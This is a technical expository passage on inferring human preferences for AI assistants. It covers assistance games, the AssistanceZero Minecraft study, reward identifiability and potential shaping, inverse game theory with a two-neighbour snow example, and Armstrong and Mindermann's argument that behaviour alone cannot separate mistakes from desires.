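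Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues (2021), in *Behaviour-conditioned policies for cooperative reinforcement learning tasks*, had found much the same on a smaller scale. They trained one network to identify a partner's habits or skill and a second to act on that information. The pair outperformed a single network that learned both jobs together. In a simple matching game, the pair's advantage appeared when the partner was harder to predict.

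Sixteen people then tried the Minecraft assistant. Each built the same house five times. The first was for practice, and the other four were done in random order with no assistant, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an experienced human player. The imitation-trained assistant had learned first to predict builders' actions and then to copy recordings of a human helper. Participants rated its helpfulness at an average of 1.7 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 3.1 for AssistanceZero and 4.0 for the human.

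People also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They liked how it responded to corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person broke a block or two, it removed the rest of the extra blocks. The theory predicts this behaviour, since breaking a block is evidence about the plan.

The test was easier than value learning in one important way, because the researchers gave each participant a plan and could count mistakes against it. They couldn't count mistakes about Ana's values this way, because they can't choose her values for her.

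### Where the human model came from

AssistanceZero worked with real people partly because its human model was based on real people. The researchers recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions. In half of the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half they had a human helper who couldn't see the plan. The researchers then trained models to imitate these recordings. For comparison, they trained two models purely to maximise reward, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. The PPO version included a bonus for randomness, which makes it approximately Boltzmann-rational.

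They measured how well each model predicted people's actions by its *cross-entropy*, which is the average log loss, so lower is better.

| Simulated builder | Cross-entropy on people's actions | Share of the house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser (PPO) | 12.2 | 99% |
| Reward maximiser (AlphaZero) | 6.9 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.9 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 2.0 | 75% |
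| Real people | – | 80% |

A cross-entropy of 1.9 means the model typically gave a person's actual next move a probability of about 15 per cent, which is good when there are thousands of possible moves. The AlphaZero model typically gave it about one chance in 1,000, and the PPO model about one in 200,000. The reward maximisers also built much faster than people, while the imitator built more slowly because its small errors accumulated. Combining imitation with planning produced a builder that moved like a person and worked at about human speed. The researchers used it to train the assistant for the human study.

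They then tested each assistant with all the human models. The assistants that had trained with reward maximisers did worst. This is a serious warning for the 2022 proposal, whose simulated users would have built-in reward functions and might well learn to pursue them by reinforcement learning. In Minecraft, simulated users trained this way wanted the same houses as people but built them so differently that practising with them prepared an assistant poorly.

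Encouragingly, 18 recordings were enough to do much better. However, the researchers knew which house each person was trying to build, so the model could learn how people act *given* their goal. A recording of Ana's walks isn't labeled with her goal.

### What the theory added in 2026

The assistants described so far learned from thousands of simulated games. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether two players can instead learn to cooperate while they play, and be guaranteed to do well. In each of $T$ rounds, the person has a preference $\theta_t$, which may change from round to round. She acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward. The players have to work out together what her actions should mean.

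There are far too many possible codes to try them all. With ten preferences and five actions for each player, there are $5^{10} \times 5^5$ pairs of policies, or about 30 billion. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues made the search manageable by treating the assistant's policy as a set of paired signals and responses. Each new pair adds less value when the existing pairs already serve most preferences well, and fast approximate methods exist for problems with such diminishing returns. They measured success by

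$$\alpha \max_{\pi_H, \pi_R} \sum_t r(\pi_H, \pi_R; \theta_t) \;-\; \sum_t r(\pi_H^t, \pi_R^t; \theta_t),$$

which compares the players' actual total with a fraction $\alpha$ of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Their algorithms achieve this with $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent. Any remaining shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, roughly in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$, or $T^{-1/2}$ if the players agree on a code for announcing changes of policy before they start. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction, unless a standard assumption about computational difficulty is false.

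These are the first efficient algorithms with such a guarantee, but they rely on two strong conditions. The assistant must see the reward after every round, a signal that an observer of Ana's walks doesn't have. The person must also follow an algorithm, one that rarely changes its plan so that the assistant has time to adapt.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies a case where the assistant can infer the goal from a single action without seeing any reward. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose she wants the wide shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 0.2. She puts her block at the side.

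An ordinary IRL robot assumes that she is acting as if she were alone. Someone who wanted the wide shape would certainly have used the side, and someone who wanted the tall one would have done so half the time, because either place would suit her. The posterior for the wide shape is therefore

$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

The robot still favours the tall shape, so it puts its own block on top. If she had put hers on top, the robot would have put its own at the side, which also makes the tall shape. So she can't get the wide shape whatever she does, even if the robot assumes that she is perfectly rational.

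The *pragmatic* robot proposed by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac assumes that she chose her action with the robot's reaction in mind. If she had wanted the tall shape, she would have done better to put her block on top, because that would make her goal clear, whereas the robot might misunderstand a block at the side. The robot therefore infers from a block at the side that she wants the wide shape, and puts its own block there too.

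This works whatever the robot believed at first, and she loses nothing by signalling, because someone who wants the tall shape can start with either block. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning gives the best possible joint strategy whenever each goal has its own distinguishing action and the person loses nothing by taking it. The calculation takes about as long as planning for a known goal.

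LILA's agents developed their code by practising together, whereas here each player can work it out from the task. In principle, a person could therefore use the code with a robot she has never met. But Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method on idealised players rather than people. If someone wants the tall shape but puts her block at the side without considering the robot, she will get the wide one.

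## What rational behaviour leaves undetermined, alone and in games

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot could tell what the person wanted from a single block because it had only two goals to choose between. An observer that considers every possible reward function has a much harder job. Suppose that Ana makes no mistakes, or makes them exactly as the Boltzmann-rational model predicts with a $\beta$ the observer knows, and that the observer can watch her forever. Her reward function is *identifiable* if, under these assumptions, it is the only one that fits everything she does. It is never fully identifiable from her behaviour in a single environment. Real mistakes add to the ambiguity, but much of it would remain without them.

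### Constants, units and hidden tastes

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. A reward function does so if the agent can never do better by departing from the policy for one step and then returning to it. Each possible departure gives one linear inequality, so these reward functions form a region with flat sides, which is usually large.

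The set of reward functions consistent with an agent's behaviour always contains every constant reward, including zero. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also prove that the reward functions $R$ and $\alpha R + c$ produce the same behaviour in every environment, for any positive $\alpha$ and any constant $c$. They compare choosing between such functions to choosing between dollars and cents, and argue that an observer needn't choose.

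They take a different view of ambiguity that comes from watching the agent in only one environment. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square $x$. Perhaps only $x$ is rewarding, or perhaps square $y$ also gives a small reward and the agent passes through it whenever that doesn't lengthen the trip. An experimenter can find out which by moving the walls. If the agent settles for $y$ once $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ at most four, then $y$ is rewarding, and the distances show roughly how much.

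The Boltzmann-rational model removes some of this ambiguity. Under a constant reward, Ana would take each route equally often, so a clear preference for one route rules out a constant reward. The model also fixes the scale of her rewards if the observer knows $\beta$. Otherwise, doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ would predict the same choices.

### The same walk for two different reasons

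A less obvious ambiguity is *potential shaping*. Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and change the reward for going from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The person now receives the discounted potential of each state she enters and pays the potential of each state she leaves. Over a long walk, these amounts cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

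Only the potential of the starting state is left, and she cannot change it. Every action gains or loses the same amount, so she chooses as before.

Here is an example with three states: the corner, the park and the high street. Turning left at the corner leads to the park and turning right leads to the high street. After walking along either, Ana is back at the corner the next evening. The discount factor is 0.9 per step. These two reward functions describe very different people:

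| | Turning left | Turning right | Walking through the park | Walking along the high street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes the park | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| She likes turning left | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If she likes the park, turning left is worth $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ more than turning right, because the park comes one step later. If she likes turning left itself, the turn is worth 1.8 more immediately. With $\beta = 1$, she turns left on 86 per cent of evenings in both cases. Shaping the first reward function with a potential of 2 in the park and zero elsewhere gives the second.

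Now the council re-lays the paths so that left leads to the high street and right leads to the park. Ana turns left on 14 per cent of evenings if she likes the park, but still on 86 per cent if she likes turning left. If she likes the park but the assistant that drives her home has inferred a reward function that favours turning left, it will take her down the high street every time.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1999 proof by Ng and colleagues that shaping preserves the best policies in every environment. Ana's case does not contradict that proof, because the proof lets the reward depend on where an action leads. In the old layout, Ana earned 1.8 for turning left and arriving in the park. If the reward was for arriving, it moves with the park and she still goes there, but if it was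 for turning left, it stays with the turn. Turning left always led to the park in the old layout, so no number of walks in that layout could show which was true.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how much freedom remains when a person chooses in nearly the Boltzmann-rational way. Choose any number $v(s)$ for each state. Exactly one reward function then produces the observed policy $\pi$ and makes $v(s)$ the value of being in state $s$:

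$$r(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

Ana's behaviour determines the first term but gives no information about $v$. With 100 states and four actions in each, the reward function has 400 entries. The policy fixes 300 of them, leaving 100 free.

Any method that returns a single reward function must therefore assume some $v$. Cao and colleagues argue that many IRL methods implicitly make it constant, as if the person looked no further than her next step. In the example, a constant $v$ would make turning left worth 1.8 more than turning right and the park worth no more than the high street, which is wrong if Ana likes the park.

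### Watching the same person in different places

A few evenings in the new layout would show whether Ana likes the park or likes turning left. Observing her when she is less patient would also help. With a discount factor of 0.5, the park one step ahead is worth only 1 at the corner, so someone who likes the park turns left on 73 per cent of evenings. Someone who likes turning left gets her reward at once, so she still turns left on 86 per cent.

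Cao and colleagues prove that two such sets of observations can be enough. If two people share a reward function but have different discount factors or face different transitions, their policies together determine that function up to a constant, provided the observer knows both discount factors and the two situations differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a way to tell when the situations are too similar. The reward remains ambiguous if different shaping in each environment can turn it into the same new reward function.

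Ana's two layouts fail this test. She reaches one of the two streets every evening, so adding a reward of 5 to both streets would not change what she does. The observer learns that she prefers the park to the high street, but not whether she would rather stay at the corner and talk to a friend. To learn that, it would also have to see her in a layout where one of the turns leaves her at the corner.

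Amin and Singh ask how quickly an experimenter could learn an agent's reward function if the experimenter could decide where every action leads. In their method, the agent first chooses between pairs of states. The experimenter keeps the preferred state from each pair until only the best remains, then finds the worst in the same way. The agent then chooses between staying where it is and taking a gamble that leads to the best state with probability $p$ and otherwise to the worst. If the agent is indifferent when $p = 0.7$, its current state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

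Each environment can test many states at once, and each result halves the remaining range. For 100 states, the experimenter needs about seven environments to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven more to place all the others to within 1 per cent. The number of environments grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the precision required.

Because no one could rearrange Ana's town so freely, Amin and Singh also studied an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. On average, the best method that used a single maze still misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5. They prove that choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible is close to the best strategy, though it may need somewhat more mazes than the ideal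 sequence.

A meta-learned observer therefore has to see how the same agent's choices change between settings. Rabinowitz and colleagues' ToMnet watched each agent in several mazes, so it had evidence that could separate many tastes. Varying the mazes only *between* agents would not have provided that evidence. If Ana has only ever walked in the old layout, the observer is in the same position as the game-playing agent whose two rules always looked alike, and its belief stays at the training share. If nine in ten simulated walkers who behave like Ana are park lovers, it will remain 90 per cent sure that she is one, and it may well be right, since few people care about left turns.

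### What comparisons and gambles add

An observer can also ask people to compare two trajectories, or two short fragments of them. Skalse and colleagues worked out what would remain ambiguous with unlimited data of several kinds, all from one environment:

| Data | What remains ambiguous |
|---|---|
| Optimal choices, from someone who sometimes takes every action that ties for best | Everything except which actions are best |
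| Boltzmann-rational choices, with $\beta$ known | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping that gives every starting state the same potential, and rewards for anything unreachable |
| Choices between gambles over complete trajectories | The same, and the scale |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Only rewards for impossible transitions |
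| Error-free comparisons of fragments | At least the scale, often more, and rewards for impossible transitions |

Noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones. Someone who never errs always picks the better fragment, so their choices reveal only the order. Under the Boltzmann-rational model with $\beta = 1$, picking the better fragment 73 per cent of the time implies that it is better by 1, and picking it 88 per cent of the time implies that it is better by 2. This inference works only if people's errors follow the assumed formula exactly.

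Inference also depends on what people are comparing, and most methods assume it is the total reward within each fragment. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two clips of a speeding car. One ends just before the car hits a wall. In the other, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher total because it leaves out the crash, yet most people would surely prefer the second.

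Knox and colleagues propose that people judge *regret* instead, meaning how far the actions shown fall short of the best available. They prove that unlimited comparisons of regret identify a reward function with the right optimal policies, whereas comparisons of total reward sometimes don't. For example, if both clips always last two minutes, the totals can't show whether Ana's reward for each minute is −1 or +1, because either value changes both totals equally. Yet she should hurry home if it is −1 and never arrive if it is +1. The regret model also predicted people's preferences better in a grid-world task. It assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which is less likely in an unfamiliar domain.

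This doesn't conflict with the table, which allows comparisons between fragments of different lengths. Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two sources always helps if each resolves an ambiguity that the other doesn't. But most of the sources they studied leave similar ambiguities when the environment is fixed, so adding a second environment is often more useful than adding a second source.

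### When the remaining ambiguity matters

Ambiguity does no harm if all the reward functions that still fit the data would lead an assistant to do the same thing. In the old layout, an assistant driving Ana home should turn left whether she likes the park or the turn. Skalse and colleagues find that nearly every source in the table is enough to find the best policy in the environment that produced the data. Error-free comparisons are an exception, because they may show that Ana ranks the park first, the high street second and the canal path third, but not whether she would give up a guaranteed walk along the high street for an even chance of the park or the canal path.

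Ana's choices may not show an assistant how to help her when it can do things that she never could. Suppose that the park path floods on half of all evenings and she can't see it from the corner. Walking there might be worth 2 to her whether the path is flooded or dry, or it might be worth 4 when dry and nothing when flooded. Both possibilities average 2, so they predict the same choices at the corner. An assistant that could drain the path would double the average value of the walk in the second case but waste its effort in the first.

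Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If rewards can depend on where an action leads, then for every action whose consequences differ in the new environment, the data are consistent with any expected reward. This holds even if the observer knows the exact value of every action in the old environment. The theorem describes the worst case, and an observer with a sensible prior would rarely do so badly. But its estimates for these actions would depend on that prior, and these are the actions that make a powerful assistant useful.

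The choice of units starts to matter when an assistant serves two people. Doubling all of Ana's rewards changes nothing she does alone, but an assistant that adds her rewards to her neighbour's would then side with her more often.

### Two neighbours and a snowy path

Inferring what people want becomes harder again when their choices affect one another. The usual assumption is that they have reached a *Nash equilibrium*, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own action. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, use a broader idea called a *correlated equilibrium*, in which people may follow a shared signal, such as a traffic light, and nobody gains by disobeying it. If $p$ is the observed probability of each combination of actions, then player $i$'s payoffs $u_i$ must satisfy

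$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i, a_{-i})\bigl[u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i', a_{-i})\bigr] \ge 0$$

for every action $a_i$ and every alternative $a_i'$, where $a_{-i}$ stands for the other players' actions. *Inverse game theory* runs this backwards, starting from $p$ and looking for payoffs that fit. As with a single agent, payoffs of zero always do.

Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove that in many common types of game, such as drivers competing for roads, a computer can efficiently find payoffs that fit the players' behaviour if it already knows the structure of the game. In some games, this includes which players affect which. If it has to infer the structure too, the problem is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. In either case, the payoffs it finds may fit the behaviour and still be badly wrong.

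Suppose that Ana and her neighbour Ben share a path, and that each can clear half of it after a snowfall or stay in. Both stay in. They might be playing this game, where the first number in each pair is Ana's payoff and the second is Ben's:

| | Ben clears | Ben stays in |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana clears** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Ana stays in** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each does better by staying in, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer a clear path to an uncleared one. In the usual terms, clearing is cooperation and staying in is defection. But perhaps both of them love fresh snow:

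| | Ben clears | Ben stays in |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana clears** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Ana stays in** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now both of them get their favourite outcome by staying in. In the first game, a helper should get the whole path cleared, perhaps by arranging a binding agreement, which would raise both payoffs from 1 to 2. In the second, the same agreement would lower both payoffs from 2 to 0, so the helper should leave the snow alone.

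Watching for mistakes wouldn't distinguish the two games either. In both, staying in earns each person 1 more than clearing, whatever the other does, so Boltzmann-rational neighbours with $\beta = 1$ would stay in 73 per cent of the time. The second table is the first with 2 subtracted from each person's payoff when the neighbour clears and 1 added when the neighbour stays in. An amount that depends only on Ben's action can't affect Ana's choice, even if it makes up most of what she cares about.

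Multi-agent IRL often has this problem. *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021) reduces the task to a separate single-agent problem for each player. Ben's actions then become part of Ana's surroundings, and her behaviour needn't show whether she likes what he does.

Freihaut and Ramponi (2024) illustrate the ambiguity in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with two hunters who can hunt a stag together or catch hares alone. If both hunt the stag, an observer learns that neither would gain by being the only one to switch to hares, but not what each would get if both switched. The inferred game may therefore have equilibria that the real one lacks. They recommend a model in which players choose somewhat randomly, which gives each game a single equilibrium. This rules out many wrong games,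 but not the wrong snow game, because the random choices still depend only on the difference in payoff between a player's own options.

Stronger assumptions about the game can supply the missing information. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies *zero-sum* games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. If the players have $m$ and $n$ actions and follow the Boltzmann choice rule, their behaviour gives $m + n - 2$ equations. With ten actions each, that is 18 equations for 100 unknown payoffs. The observer can recover the game only if it can describe every payoff using at most 18 unknown weights and the equations are different enough to determine all the weights. The zero-sum assumption would rule out both snow games, because the neighbours can gain together.

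As with comparisons, imperfect players can reveal more than perfect ones. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) considers games in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. A perfectly rational responder never takes an action that is always worse than some alternative, so the observer can't learn how much worse it is. A responder who sometimes takes that action by mistake lets the observer estimate how much.

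Real data rarely show an exact equilibrium. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan, 2026) therefore chooses the payoffs under which the players would have had least to gain by changing their actions. In simulated competition between firms, this method stayed accurate when the observations were noisy or inconsistent, while an earlier family of methods gave degenerate answers. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) compares assumptions about how drivers at a simulated junction settle who goes first, including that they follow a shared signal and that each responds, with some randomness, to the other's last action. It found trade-offs between ease of calculation and realism, so the observer has to choose a theory of interaction as well as a theory of individual choice.

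The best way to tell the snow games apart is again to change the environment. Suppose that Ben makes a binding promise to copy whatever Ana does. Ana then chooses between both of them clearing the path and neither clearing it. In the prisoner's dilemma, clearing gives her 2 rather than 1, so she clears. If she loves the snow, clearing gives her 0 rather than 2, so she stays in. We therefore learn more about which game they are playing from this one choice than from watching both of them stay indoors all winter.

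### How much one person counts in another's choices

People also care about one another, which the payoff tables have left out. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, model this with utilities that include other people's utilities. In a simple version, Ana's utility is

$$U_{\text{Ana}} = R_{\text{Ana}} + \alpha\, R_{\text{Ben}},$$

where each $R$ is a person's own welfare and $\alpha$ is the weight that she gives Ben's. Suppose that she drives him to the station, which costs her 1 and is worth 3 to him. The lift is worth $-1 + 3\alpha$ to her. With $\beta = 1$, she would offer it 27 per cent of the time if she gave his welfare no weight and 88 per cent of the time if she weighed it equally with her own. If the observer began with equal confidence in the two possibilities, one lift raises the probability of equal weight to 0.77.

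Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues set out to explain how children learn so much about morality from a few examples. In their account, a child infers how much adults weigh general principles, such as favouring relatives, favouring one's own group or counting everyone, rather than learning a separate weight for every pair of people. The child can then use evidence about a few people to make predictions about people they have never met. This is close to the aim of meta-learning, with the principles acting as a prior over individual weights. The evidence for the model comes from simulations, which show that such learning is possible but not that children do it this way.

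They also suggest that people change their weights to match those of people they value, or to fit their feelings about particular individuals. Someone who befriends one member of a group she had ignored may then give more weight to the whole group. An assistant that treated Ana's weights as fixed would miss such a change.

Inferring the weights depends on knowing what is good for each person. We can see this in the snow games if we read the tables as describing welfare. In the prisoner's dilemma, clearing her half lowers Ana's welfare by 1 and raises Ben's by 2, so she should do it if $\alpha$ is greater than a half. Staying in is therefore evidence that she doesn't care much about him. In the second game, clearing makes both of them worse off, so even someone who cared about Ben as much as herself would stay in. An observer that confused the games could mistake a considerate neighbour for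 a selfish one.

The lift to the station is ambiguous in the same way. Ana would offer Ben a lift just as often if she weighed his welfare equally with her own as if she gave it no weight but enjoyed the drive enough for it to be worth 2 to her overall. An observer could separate these explanations by checking whether she makes the same drive when he isn't going. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) presents a method for separating people's altruism from their own rewards, so that a system can generate behaviour with more or less altruism than the people it observed. The separation matters to an assistant that serves both neighbours, because if it adds Ana's utility to Ben's when hers already includes his welfare, it will count his welfare twice.

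## Why behaviour cannot separate mistakes from desires

An observer can resolve many of the ambiguities in rational behaviour by watching the same person in different environments, but this doesn't separate mistakes from desires. Ana may follow the crowd during phone calls by mistake, or because she likes the company. A helpful assistant would steer her to the park in the first case and leave her alone in the second. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer can't tell which is true from any amount of behaviour unless it also assumes something about Ana that it didn't learn by watching her.

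### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is a reward function with values between −1 and 1 and $p$ is a planner that turns $R$ into the person's policy, $p(R) = \pi$. They make the observer's job as easy as possible by assuming it knows the whole policy from the start. It knows what Ana would do in every state, so it can't learn anything more by watching her.

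An observer can't work out either what Ana wants or how well she plans from her behaviour alone. Any reward function, even one under which she hates parks, crowds and getting home, can be paired with a planner that turns it into her actual policy, because one possible planner outputs that policy whatever reward function it receives. Likewise, any planner that can produce her policy will do so for some reward function. An observer that assumes how well Ana plans can learn something about what she wants, and vice versa.

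The same gap appears in the Bayesian calculation. To update on Ana's policy, the observer needs its probability under each reward function:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p).$$

This cannot be calculated until somebody supplies $P(p)$, the prior over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann see this need for a prior as a case of David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can imply how they ought to be.

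Playing safe doesn't help much either. Let $V_R^{\sigma}$ be the total reward that an assistant's policy $\sigma$ earns under $R$, and let its *regret* be the shortfall from the best possible total. If we add the regret under $R$ to the regret under the opposite reward function, $-R$, the assistant's own total cancels:

$$\text{Reg}(\sigma, R) + \text{Reg}(\sigma, -R) = \max_{\sigma'} V_R^{\sigma'} - \min_{\sigma'} V_R^{\sigma'}.$$

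The right side is the regret of the worst possible policy under $R$, so at least one of the two regrets must be at least half of that. So whatever the assistant does, its regret is at least half the maximum under some reward function that fits Ana's behaviour. Suppose it must choose her route, and one route is worth 1 and the other −1, so the maximum regret is 2. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1 whichever route is better, and any other rule does worse in one of the two cases.

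Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards. It describes the worst case over every conceivable reward function, most of which are absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that favouring simple explanations doesn't help here, although it is usually enough to overcome "no free lunch" theorems like this one.

### Three explanations that fit everybody

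Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs that reproduce any policy exactly. They call them *degenerate*, because they fit Ana's behaviour without explaining it.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: outputs her policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually does in each state, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does |
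| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always chooses as badly as possible |

*Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* states them more plainly: people have no preferences, they are always fully rational, or they are always fully anti-rational. An assistant that accepted the first explanation would have no reason to do anything for Ana. Under the second, it would help her follow the crowd, and under the third, it would try to prevent whatever she was about to do.

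All three sound silly, so we might expect a preference for simple explanations to exclude them. The standard measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, written $K$, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. For a pair, the program must output both the planner and the reward function.

Any pair that fits Ana yields her policy in one short extra step, by applying the planner to the reward function. Her policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than any such pair. A programmer can also turn her policy into a degenerate pair with a few more lines of code. For the second pair, those lines would read: "given a state and an action, run the policy on the state, and return 1 if it picks that action." Putting the two steps together gives

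$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \;\le\; K(\pi) + c_1 \;\le\; K(p, R) + c_1 + c_2$$

for *every* pair $(p, R)$ that fits, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the lengths of the extra steps. So the degenerate pairs are always among the simplest explanations, give or take a few lines.

A similar trick reverses any sensible explanation. Define $-p$ as the planner that does with $R$ what $p$ would do with $-R$. Then

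$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

If Ana loves the park and usually manages to get there, then in the reversed pair she hates the park and is bad at avoiding it. Both pairs predict the same walks, and their programs differ by little more than two minus signs.

### Is the sensible explanation longer?

Favouring simple explanations would make the problem worse if the explanation we would endorse were much longer than the degenerate ones. A simplicity prior usually halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit in its program, so an explanation 100 bits longer would start out about $10^{30}$ times less likely. No observed behaviour could close the gap, because both explanations predict the same behaviour.

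Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part as a conjecture. They believe it mainly because a sensible pair has to specify people's mistakes in detail. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair must treat this effect as a mistake, specify its size, and account for it being stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, because in two of them Ana never errs and in the third she errs as much as possible at every step.

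They also argue that people's judgements of what counts as a mistake vary too much to follow from behaviour by a simple rule. Joan Miller found systematic differences in how Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles. People disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

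One critic thought that these reasons showed the sensible pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the policy. The shortest program that behaves like Ana might itself contain desires and a fallible way of pursuing them, in which case the policy and the sensible pair would be about equally complex. Armstrong replied that a program for the sensible pair has to contain the size of Ana's mistake in every state as well as her behaviour, and that nobody has found a simple way to calculate the size of her mistakes from her behaviour.

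The critic may be right, since nobody knows what the shortest program for a person looks like. But even then, the sensible pair would only be about as simple as the degenerate pairs and its own reversal. Which pair is simplest would depend on a few bits, and so on the choice of programming language. A language in which "find the maximum" is a basic command slightly favours the pair in which people pursue what they want, while one built around "find the minimum" could favour the reversal.

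The choice of language can determine which pair counts as simplest. Someone could design a language in which "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair needs an enormous program. Switching between two languages changes the length of the shortest programs by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, meaning those in which steps like applying a planner or reversing a sign take only short programs. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but a designer who picked one because it made the sensible pair short would be assuming the answer that the method is supposed to infer.

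Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't solve the problem. If the measure also counts running time, the indifferent planner still does well, because it takes hardly longer to run than the policy itself. The other two pairs would be slower, since they run the policy once for every available action, but a planner that can read the reward function's code can avoid the repetition. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex rules out all three pairs, but it still allows a mixture that uses one degenerate pair for half the states and another for the rest. Armstrong has said that two bits of information would exclude the three original pairs. But others almost as bad would replace them, and excluding all of those would more or less mean writing out the sensible pair by hand.

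### The smoker and the training population

Meta-learning seems to avoid this problem because a trained observer gives definite answers. To see where those answers come from, suppose Ben smokes and says he wants to quit. He may be an addict who would be better off stopping, or he may like both smoking and complaining about it.

An observer has trained on simulated smokers, 5 per cent of whom are addicts who want to quit. These addicts complain about smoking 80 per cent of the time, and the other smokers 10 per cent of the time. Ben complains. The probability that he wants to quit is

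$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.1} = 0.30.$$

If half of the simulated smokers had been addicts, the same complaint would have given 0.89. The first observer would probably hand Ben a lighter and the second would hide his cigarettes. More complaints bring the two closer together, but only if the designers made contented smokers complain less:

| Share of simulated smokers who want to quit | How often the others complain | Posterior after one complaint | After three |
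|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 30% | 96% |
| 50% | 10% | 89% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 80% | 50% | 50% |

Researchers could measure how often real smokers complain, but to measure how many of the complainers really want to quit, they would first have to decide what counts as really wanting to. In the simulation, the designers make an agent an addict by giving it a reward function that favours quitting and a planner that gives in to cravings. Other designers could build an agent that smokes and complains in exactly the same way, but give it a reward function that favours both smoking and complaining. From the same behaviour, an observer trained on the first population would conclude that the agent wants to quit, and an observer trained on the second would conclude with equal confidence that it does not.

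The same is true of any two pairs that produce the same policy. Observing behaviour doesn't change their relative odds from those set in training, as with game rules that always look alike. The training population therefore contains a *normative assumption*, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for an assumption about people's aims or mistakes that observation can't supply.

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, compare normative assumptions to labels in machine learning. They argue that a system can't learn values from unlabelled behaviour, so somebody has to label at least some of it. One of their examples is the assumption that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is angry, and that this is bad. Another is that moral values matter more than tastes. They think writing a complete list of these assumptions by hand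 would be prohibitively complex.

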